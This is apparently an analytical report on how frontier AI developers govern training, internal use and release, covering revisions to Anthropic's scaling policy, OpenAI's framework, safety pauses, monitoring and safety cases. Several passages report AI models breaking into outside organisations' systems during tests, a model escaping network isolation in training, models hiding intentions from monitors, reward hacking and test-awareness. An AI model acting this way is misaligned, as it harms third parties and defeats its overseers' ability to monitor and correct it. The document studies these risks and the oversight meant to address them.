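| Who decides? | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body, such as a safety council |
| Who can veto? | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee | Either executive, by refusing approval; the board and the trust when the argument about other developers' risks plays a major role | The same governance body |
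| Who can overrule a decision to release? | The board | Nobody named in the policy, though the board keeps its general authority | Nobody named in the framework |

### When developers run the tests

All of these people depend on test results recent enough to describe the model under review. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required new tests whenever effective compute grew fourfold, and also every three months to catch improvements from further training and better tools.

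Illustration, using assumed growth rates: suppose that the computing power a developer uses for its largest models grows fivefold each year, and that better methods make each unit of it three times as effective. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 5 × 3 = 15 a year. The time *t*, in years, that it takes to grow fourfold satisfies 15^*t* = 4, so

*t* = ln 4 / ln 15 ≈ 1.386 / 2.708 ≈ 0.51 years, or about six months.

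At these illustrative rates, the three-month rule would have required a test long before the fourfold rule did. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months, which is almost as long as the fourfold rise takes here. It explained that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than test thoroughly and improve their methods.

Developers can release models much faster than this. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025 and Opus 4.6 about ten weeks later, in early February 2026. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and by 18 November, eleven weeks later, was holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet OpenAI's safety standards. At the growth rates in the illustration, effective compute would rise only about 1.7-fold in ten weeks, so a developer that relied on the fourfold rule alone could release two models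 before a new test was due.

Growth in computing power is also a less reliable guide to new abilities than it was in 2023. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less additional training than before. It therefore tied testing to deployments, using quick automated tests and occasional slower studies to check that the quick tests are still accurate. The drawback is that many launch decisions may rest mainly on the quick tests.

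Anthropic's first policy also had a safety margin. Staff were supposed to set tests so that a model that passed would remain below the danger level even after effective compute grew sixfold. In the illustration, sixfold growth takes about eight months and the next test is due after three, which leaves the company roughly five months to finish testing and strengthen its safeguards before the margin runs out.

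Reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that its tests in one area had not been explicitly designed to show a sixfold margin, and that it had relied on rough estimates because its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. Its latest tests had also finished three days late, and some had left out basic techniques for getting better answers from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Anthropic considered the risk from these lapses minimal. The delay was short and gave staff time to improve the tests, but the missing techniques could have made a model look less capable than it was.

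Anthropic replaced the sixfold rule with a requirement to estimate informally how a model's abilities would change. The new requirement reflected the state of the science more accurately, but it removed a number that outsiders could have used to check whether the company had left itself enough time.

### Where the process gave way

Procedures can fail because people skip them, rush them or give too little weight to the results. OpenAI's history includes a case of each.

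In 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, its partner Microsoft tested an early version of the model on users of the Bing search engine in India. The two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to approve such releases but had not approved this one. Kevin Roose reported the claim in The New York Times' *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024), based on the account of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, but later confirmed that some had used an early version of GPT-4 without prior review by the board.

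Keach Hagey's *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025), in The Wall Street Journal, reports that an OpenAI director learned from an employee, not from management, that a test had started without the joint board's approval. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three new features of GPT-4. When one director, Helen Toner, asked for the records, she found approval for only one of the three. The joint board had the authority to approve or refuse, but a product team at a partner company could start a test without it, and the people responsible for oversight found out by chance. An approval rule is much stronger if the systems that put a model online will not run it until somebody has recorded the approval.

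OpenAI ran safety tests before it released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, but the launch date left little time for them. In *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* (2024), The Washington Post reported that staff had compressed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, and that the company had invited employees to a launch party before it knew the results. GPT-4o was one of the first major releases under the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had published five months earlier.

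OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that the company was rethinking how it ran the tests. In the system card, published that August, OpenAI rated the model's overall risk as medium, a level at which the framework allowed release. The rushed schedule therefore does not show that OpenAI released a model it should have withheld. But there would have been almost no time to investigate an unexpected finding near the end of the week, so the results could have been of little use to anyone who wanted a delay. The 2025 version of the framework still sets no minimum period for testing.

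The failure in April 2025 was different because some testers had noticed that something was wrong and OpenAI launched anyway. On 25 April, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with them too readily, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's unusually detailed account of its decision, the update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

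Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small A/B test suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, so they had no data to support their impression. OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

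The Preparedness Framework would probably not have prevented this, even though OpenAI had published the new version only ten days before the update. It covers only severe, large-scale harm, and sycophancy is not one of its tracked categories, so a model can pass that review and still behave badly towards millions of people.

OpenAI responded by making problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality, grounds for blocking a launch. It promised to explicitly approve each new model's behaviour, and to block a launch on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions even when user metrics looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and let some users try updates early and comment on them. Testers' doubts can now stop a release before anyone has a measure for the problem, but the decision still rests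 with the people approving the launch, who went ahead in April despite hearing similar doubts.

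## Rules that apply before release: training and internal use

A company that checks a model only just before release will miss any harm the model does earlier. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in an internal test. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*. Later that month, Anthropic revealed that three of its models had intruded into the systems of three organisations during tests, according to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026).

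Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its commercial products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, customers were using better-protected models than the company's own testers. Some of this difference is deliberate, because capability tests use versions that rarely refuse requests. During those tests, the laboratory has to rely on other protections.

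A model used only inside the company can also speed up work on its successor. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report.

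If AI systems took over this work entirely, each could build a better version of itself, which is called recursive self-improvement. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* describes a post in which OpenAI warned that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or supervise. OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening and that nobody should pursue it until it could be done safely. By the time such a model was considered for release, its developer might have been using it for months to build the next one.

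OpenAI's framework did little to prevent that at High, the lower of its two levels. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that a High rating for self-improvement triggers only security controls. Those controls protect the model from theft but do not limit how OpenAI's researchers use it.

### The Critical level and the August pauses

If a model in development reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". This duty applies even if OpenAI never releases the model.

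OpenAI first had to apply this rule to Astra. The rule covers models that reach the threshold, and on 7 August 2026 OpenAI could say only that it had not ruled out that Astra had reached it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development anyway until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI was also still dealing with the Hugging Face attack, and over the summer it stopped several kinds of work for overlapping periods.

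| What OpenAI stopped | When | What had to happen before work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running code, or using tools that could reach the internet, in its research clusters | Immediately after the Hugging Face incident | Staff checked each project and, where necessary, changed it |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | For two weeks, ending by 18 August | OpenAI strengthened its research environments and extended monitoring |
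| Work on Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements | From 7 August | Staff moved the work to upgraded environments |
| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | OpenAI put new safety and security requirements in place |

The framework required action over Astra but not over an attack by other models, so it matters which of them caused the two-week pause. OpenAI's explanations differ. On 18 August, it cited both the attack and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. On 1 September, it described the pause as a response to the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

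Before the pause, according to Fortune, OpenAI had never paused any part of its AI development over safety. The pause covered OpenAI's latest models intended for release, while the rule covers only a model at the Critical level, so at least part of the pause was OpenAI's choice. The restrictions on Astra are a clearer example of a written rule affecting research.

While the largest run was on hold, OpenAI trained and tested models on a smaller scale to study their behaviour, check its safeguards and gather evidence that the models were aligned. It restarted the run four days before it formally placed Astra at the Critical level. The run was for future versions of Astra, so OpenAI had evidently decided by then that its controls were good enough for models of that kind. It still held back some smaller experiments.

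Under one of OpenAI's new controls, automated monitors now watch all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If they detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff are therefore expected to stop work when they are unsure, whereas most release rules take effect only after someone concludes that a model is dangerous.

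OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Monitoring may not provide complete protection. ARY News cites research OpenAI published in 2025, which found that a model can learn to hide its intentions in its written reasoning if it knows it is being watched.

### The September pause

On 20 September, just over three weeks after the large run restarted, a model in training escaped its network isolation, and OpenAI began its eleven-day pause. The Associated Press reported that month that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident additional safeguards were in place.

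OpenAI's requirements in August had included better isolation from the internet. The September escape therefore suggests that the company had overestimated its safeguards, at least in the environment where the model was training. OpenAI had spent several weeks on security and still missed a gap, so the length of a pause is little evidence of whether it worked.

OpenAI has since changed how it contains and stops models. In November, it wrote that the responsible approach was to train frontier models with no live internet access. Its staff now have teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment so that engineers can find weaknesses first. IT之家 reports that OpenAI built a system called Control Room, which can cut off a research project's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Control Room is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even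 if a research team has not built an off switch into its project.

This makes it much harder for a team to ignore an order to stop, whether by accident or on purpose. But a person or an automated monitor still has to notice the problem and give the order.

### A safety case before training

In late September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers justify a large reinforcement learning run in writing before they start it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments for deploying a system, and OpenAI would apply the same kind of argument to training.

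According to *Safety Systems*, OpenAI's page listing its research, the guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigation. Several of the technical safeguards address reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. If training rewards this behaviour, the model learns to repeat it, so OpenAI recommends that developers check their training data and penalise models that exploit flaws in a test.

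It also recommends withholding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. If the reasoning affects the model's score, the model could learn to write reasoning that scores well, and people would then lose one of their best ways to detect bad intentions.

The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes another recommendation, that developers track whether models recognise when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only because it has noticed the test gives its developer false evidence of safety. OpenAI suggests setting specific levels of this awareness at which work would have to stop.

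Under the operational rules OpenAI proposes, several senior managers would review each safety case, and each of them could veto the training run. They would include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of training would also be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and the company would consider both in their performance reviews. This addresses an old complaint from ethics staff at technology companies that their colleagues were rewarded for launching products and seldom for delaying them.

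If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. Developers would also have to be able to trace everything they had used a model for. A misaligned model may have produced training data for other models or graded their answers, so shutting it down might not remove its influence.

These vetoes are stronger than the powers of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations that the company's leadership can reject. Under the proposal, the head of safety could stop a run even if the head of research wanted to continue. But the managers with vetoes all work for OpenAI. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz praises the list and suggests that the board and members of the technical staff should also have a say, so that one level of management does not hold all the power. He would also treat a model's attempt to break its limits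 as an incident even when a safeguard stops it.

Mowshowitz doubts that all these measures together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. OpenAI concedes that developers will struggle to make such a case as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability.

Another critic, Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects to what he sees as OpenAI's assumption that training must go ahead and that the company will try to minimize incidents. He thinks the public expects a guarantee that training will not interfere with other people's systems, and that a laboratory that cannot give one should not train. A safety case could meet this standard if the managers reviewing it had to reject it whenever the evidence was incomplete. Whether they would do so depends on how much remaining risk OpenAI decides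 to accept.

The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. OpenAI began applying them in September while it worked on a framework to "codify" them, and by 18 November it described safety cases as a process it had introduced.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for outside assessments that focus first on training and internal use. ITPro reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate, among other things, whether training gave models a reason to work secretly against their developers and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour.

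Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. The agreements, as he and ITPro describe them, provide access and public reports but do not give assessors a veto over training runs.

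### Reviews between research, internal use and release

OpenAI's post of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, extends the checks throughout a model's life, requiring a safety review before the model moves from research to internal deployment and another before external deployment. At each stage, staff assess whether the model and its safeguards together provide enough protection, given what the model can do and access.

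Reviewers need different evidence at each stage because the protections change. During research, OpenAI is less certain that a model is aligned, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and reviewers need to know whether the model could escape and whether anyone would notice. Once employees start using the model for practical work, they can connect it to the internet and company systems, and isolation no longer provides much protection. Reviewers then need evidence that the model will respect limits it may be able to break.

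OpenAI therefore also evaluates how easily monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, a property it calls monitorability. A model that writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments in which a model uses tools.

This is the most complete gate on internal use that OpenAI has described, and it would apply to a model that had not reached any capability threshold. But OpenAI's description does not specify what result a model needs to pass or what role the Safety Advisory Group has.

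The gate also has no clear place in OpenAI's formal documents. The company does not appear to have published its promised rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, which is meant to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment. OpenAI's separate framework for regulators says that risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life, including during development, so it permits early review but does not require it. The company's newest rules for training and internal use are therefore mostly in blog posts. A company can change a practice described in a blog post without amending its framework or explaining the change.

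### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would postpone pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The postponement was one of several voluntary measures he described as "first steps" towards rules he wants governments to adopt.

Amodei said no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

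The number of issues is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were, but it does show that Anthropic had a large backlog that it could reduce when it prioritized the work. A delay before pretraining also lets the company improve its security before there is a more capable model to steal or lose control of.

Amodei said that Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model it had already trained, while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

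Anthropic's other new measure is to wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research to improve the capabilities of future models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the wait is experimental and that Amodei calls it a small first step towards a speed limit on self-improvement. He argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

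As Lotz describes it, the 14-day wait applies only to research on capabilities, so employees could presumably use the model immediately for safety research or ordinary work. A model that does not advance the frontier is exempt. Anthropic can also keep using its previous model to develop the next one during the wait.

Because the company can keep using the old model during the wait, it loses only the extra speed the new model would have provided. Suppose research goes 10 percent faster with the new model than with the old one. During a 14-day wait, the company would lose about 1.4 days of work at the old pace. If the new model doubled the pace, the company would lose 14 days. The rule therefore slows research little when models improve gradually and more when a new model is much better than the last, which is also when self-improvement would be most dangerous.

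The wait may delay internal use by less than 14 days, because it begins when training ends and Anthropic would need some of that time anyway to review the model before giving it to staff. The wait can also end before outsiders are informed, because Anthropic's policy allows 30 days to publish an analysis after the company determines that an internal model poses a significantly greater risk. Researchers could already be using the model to develop its successor when the analysis appears.

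Amodei said that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. For legislation, he recommended 60 to 90 days. About ten weeks passed between the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. At that rate, a 14-day wait would take up a fifth of the time between models, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up most or all of it.

METR's finding makes the choice of length more urgent. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress, with automation as a plausible cause, and METR's estimate for well-specified tasks was also about twofold. However, the two figures use different baselines. METR compared Anthropic with itself a year earlier, when AI was already helping with the work, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed significantly. METR's estimate does not establish that Anthropic has crossed its threshold, but it suggests the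 company may have to answer the question soon.

### Altman and Brockman's capability limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed shared thresholds that a company could pass once it had shown sufficient safeguards, and limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities.

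The Greek technology site InfoCom gives the reasoning for the limits in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control even of a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what they can understand, because they might no longer be able to tell what it is doing or give it sensible instructions. Altman and Brockman would raise the limits as confidence in safety methods grows and human abilities develop, and they think society should decide how far AI may go.

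The proposal differs from the other rules because good safeguards alone would not let a company pass the limits. But it does not specify how anyone would enforce them or what governments would do. It also lacks a reliable way to measure how close a model is to the limits.

OpenAI favours perplexity, combined with other tests. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, a model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI has published a record of its models' scores to help develop a common measure of progress.

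OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are difficult to compare between laboratories. The scores also don't reflect improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, which can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became considerably more dangerous. Outsiders could not confirm that it was within the limit either, because the published scores come from OpenAI's internal code and cannot be verified externally.

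### Standing rules and one-off decisions

The table applies the questions about trigger, action and decision-maker to the measures that are meant to apply more than once.

| Measure | Trigger | Required action | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's duty at the Critical level | A model in development reaches the threshold | Have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Rule in the Preparedness Framework |
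| OpenAI's response to security alerts | A likely violation of a critical boundary | Pause unless staff establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | Safety, security and research teams | Published practice |
| OpenAI's safety cases | A frontier run of reinforcement learning | Write a safety case and obtain approval | Senior managers, each with a veto | Guidelines that OpenAI has begun to apply |
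| OpenAI's stage reviews | A move to internal or external deployment | Complete a safety review | OpenAI's reviewers, with a possible role for the Safety Advisory Group | Published practice |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | The end of training for a model that "advances the frontier" | Keep the model out of research on capabilities for 14 days | Anthropic | Voluntary experiment |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | A model approaches an agreed limit | Stay below the limit until it rises | Undecided | Proposal |

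OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's postponement of pretraining are one-off decisions. They had larger immediate effects than most of the measures in the table, but they don't oblige either company to do the same again. If another OpenAI model escapes in the same way, the company can still cite its eleven-day pause in September as a precedent, and employees or journalists may demand another. Amodei hopes to "formalize" Anthropic's steps over time, which would turn some of them into rules.

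The companies have described no penalty for breaching any of these measures. A breach would mainly damage the company's reputation, and only if outsiders found out. The 14-day wait is hard to check from outside, because only Anthropic's staff, and perhaps the evaluators it has admitted, can see which model its researchers are using. A promise that appears only in a blog post may also be harder to enforce under California's law, which covers published safety frameworks.

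### Self-judged restarts and the cost of waiting

Critics object that the company that stops work also decides when it is safe to restart. After OpenAI restricted Astra, John Strand, who owns a security firm, told Infosecurity Magazine that AI companies could not be trusted to police themselves. He said they had spent more than a year warning others about the need for safeguards without putting enough of their own in place. Amodei partly agrees, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

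Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but he does not specify what finding would lead it to stop. In a commentary on the essay, Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks the company would recognise that it had reached that point.

OpenAI's record in 2026 supports the critics. The company restarted its largest run when it judged that it had met its requirements, and a model escaped a little over three weeks later. An outside assessor might have missed the same gap, since OpenAI's engineers know their own systems best. But if OpenAI had published its restart conditions beforehand and an assessor had confirmed that the company met them, the public could at least have told whether a safeguard had failed or OpenAI had restarted too early.

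A pause can also allow some training and internal use. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training in August, and Anthropic's researchers can use an older model during the 14-day wait. Some of this work is justified, because a developer has to train models to find out whether a new training method makes them better behaved. OpenAI gave safety and alignment projects priority when it moved work to its upgraded environments.

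But researchers also learn from small-scale experiments how to get more out of the next large run, so a company that keeps experimenting during a two-week pause may fall less than two weeks behind. It could reduce this problem by publishing which kinds of research continue, how much computing power they use, and whether they aim to improve safety or capability.

The opposing worry is that pauses set developers back too far. OpenAI says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research. According to WPXI, Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead their Chinese rivals by more than six to twelve months. A six-week delay would halve Anthropic's lead over a rival three months behind.

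Investors did not appear to treat the delay as a disaster. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence about the delay's commercial effect, because the company had been public for less than two weeks, its share price had been unstable, and investors may have been reacting to something else. The effect will become clearer when customers can compare Anthropic's next model with rival models.

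Competition gives companies a reason to prefer rules that bind all of them. Altman and Brockman argue that shared standards would let developers keep building more capable models without putting the more cautious developers at a disadvantage. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. For now, a company that stops training, as OpenAI says it did in September, must do so without knowing what its rivals require of themselves.

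## Revision, exceptions and the case for and against self-binding

A developer that writes its own safety rules can avoid them without violating them by amending the document, narrowing a requirement before it takes effect, or invoking an exception that depends on what competitors do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best record of this because the company keeps old versions online and explains most changes. In version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the policy's best-known promise, to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

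### Changing the text

Anthropic's board can amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but does not need the trust's consent. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must publish any new version on or before the day it takes effect and log the changes. The public may therefore get no advance notice. Version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic announced it.

An amendment deserves the most suspicion when it removes a duty that is about to apply to the company. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote listing the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard did not cover. The old footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning expert employees controlled by a government. The new one excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, so the standard no longer required Anthropic to stop a skilled employee from stealing a model's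 weights. Later that month, the company activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

Anthropic explained that the weapons threshold concerned large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought they were more likely to do so through a jailbreak that worked on every request than by stealing the model. At the lower threshold for automated research, the main danger was a model sabotaging the company from inside, which generally does not require theft.

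These are real reasons, but the argument about weapons has a weakness. An employee who stole the weights could publish them, and anyone could then run the model without safeguards. The timing also counts against Anthropic, because only seven months earlier it had clarified which attackers the standard covered. The changelog does not show whether the company would have failed the old standard, so outsiders cannot tell whether it corrected a mistake or dropped a requirement it could not meet.

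Six weeks before the footnote changed, Anthropic had dropped a more important commitment, to define the tests for each safety level before it developed models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities do not develop in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had relied on the old commitment when defending the policy against critics. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as telling them that Anthropic would set conditions for halting after ASL-3 "by the time ASL-3 is reached". The company had withdrawn that commitment by the time it activated ASL-3. Mowshowitz complains, without naming either amendment, that Anthropic changed requirements "somewhat when inconvenient".

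### Exceptions for what competitors do

Anthropic's pledge to pause always had an exception, which the company later widened. According to GovAI, the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version, in October 2024, covered a much more ordinary situation, in which another leading developer had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, because its models would add little to the danger, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

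In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar exception that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Outsiders could easily check whether OpenAI had announced an adjustment, but OpenAI makes the other judgements itself. A company using such a clause could also weaken its safeguards until they were only slightly better than those of its least careful rival.

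Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy reversed the earlier approach, which started from strict duties that a competitor's conduct could relax. The policy now starts from looser duties that become stricter in certain situations, listed in an appendix. The two situations that can require a delay both involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that have reached Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

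If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary. If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to copy it, but not necessarily to delay.

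The appendix does not require a delay in what may be the most common situation, in which several developers are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. It also does not require one when Anthropic cannot find out what its competitors are doing, which the company expects to happen often.

The omission became more important in November 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic amended its stock-market prospectus on 10 November to state that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. The company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. The day before, Anthropic had concluded with some uncertainty in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold.

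If the appendix still has its February wording, the finding would require a delay only if Anthropic had a clear lead or all its close rivals had strong safeguards. Mathur reports Amodei saying that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, which would make a clear lead unlikely. The delay Anthropic announced that month was voluntary.

### What version 3.0 replaced

The 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the required safeguards. The 2025 version still included a promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection. Version 3.0 removed that language and strengthened several disclosure requirements.

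| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards for a more dangerous model | Pause, unless the exception for competitors applies | No general duty to pause |
| Security against state-backed thieves | A duty at the upper research threshold | A recommendation to the industry |
| AI that can replace a junior researcher | A written case that the company has reduced the main risks to acceptable levels | No separate threshold |
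| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Included in the weapons thresholds | Removed |
| Reports on risk | Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards | A report every three to six months on all public models and some internal ones |
| Plans for future safeguards | A public page with information about them | A roadmap of specific goals, with public updates |
| Outside review | Expert comments on the company's assessments | A full public review under certain conditions |

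GovAI points out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguards it already had. It promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did. The change affected the stronger measures it would have needed for later models.

The new duties require Anthropic to produce documents, but Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes that the text does little to ensure they are good. He hopes that committed employees will write useful ones and that other companies will feel pressure to match them. The reports can still affect decisions. Karnofsky observed that colleagues who considered weakening a filter after Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 were often reminded that they would have to explain the change in the next edition.

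Anthropic has amended the text several times since. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the research threshold refers to doubling the overall progress of AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. A company could double its researchers' output without doubling its progress, for example if it had too little computing power, so the clarification ruled out an easier way to reach the threshold. Anthropic also said it could still pause when the policy did not require it to.

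Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust powers over outside review and a right to regular briefings. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and the rules for updates between risk reports. The August risk report lists a further change to the research threshold and changes to redactions and governance. The trust's new powers strengthened oversight, but Anthropic's summaries of versions 3.1 to 3.3 mention no restored duty to pause.

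### The case for dropping the pledge

Anthropic credits the old policy with some successes. To meet its own standard, the company built better filters for requests about chemical and biological weapons, and it put the whole ASL-3 standard into practice at reasonable cost. Karnofsky adds that building the filters required cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and he doubts they would have done it without the policy.

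The thresholds worked less well as alarms. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests the company could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence of high risk either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and its results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such a study ends. The company took precautions anyway, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

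The next level of safeguards was also much harder to reach. Anthropic cites RAND, which considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and expects that achieving it would require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its pledge by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

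Karnofsky saw these requirements distort the company's planning. He thinks Anthropic could have met them in time only by pausing, potentially for years, or by restricting its products almost as severely. He also thinks that if the company paused alone in the current political climate, it would look alarmist and help its rivals recruit and raise money. He can imagine circumstances in which a unilateral pause would be right, but they depend on politics and on how persuasive the evidence is. He does not believe anyone can reliably define them in advance.

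In GovAI's analysis, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund say they disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They reason that a company unable to meet its own standard had to pause and fall behind, use its exception and go ahead, or drop the pledge openly. Using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to claim that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They preferred that Anthropic drop the pledge openly, partly because they had never expected it to pause.

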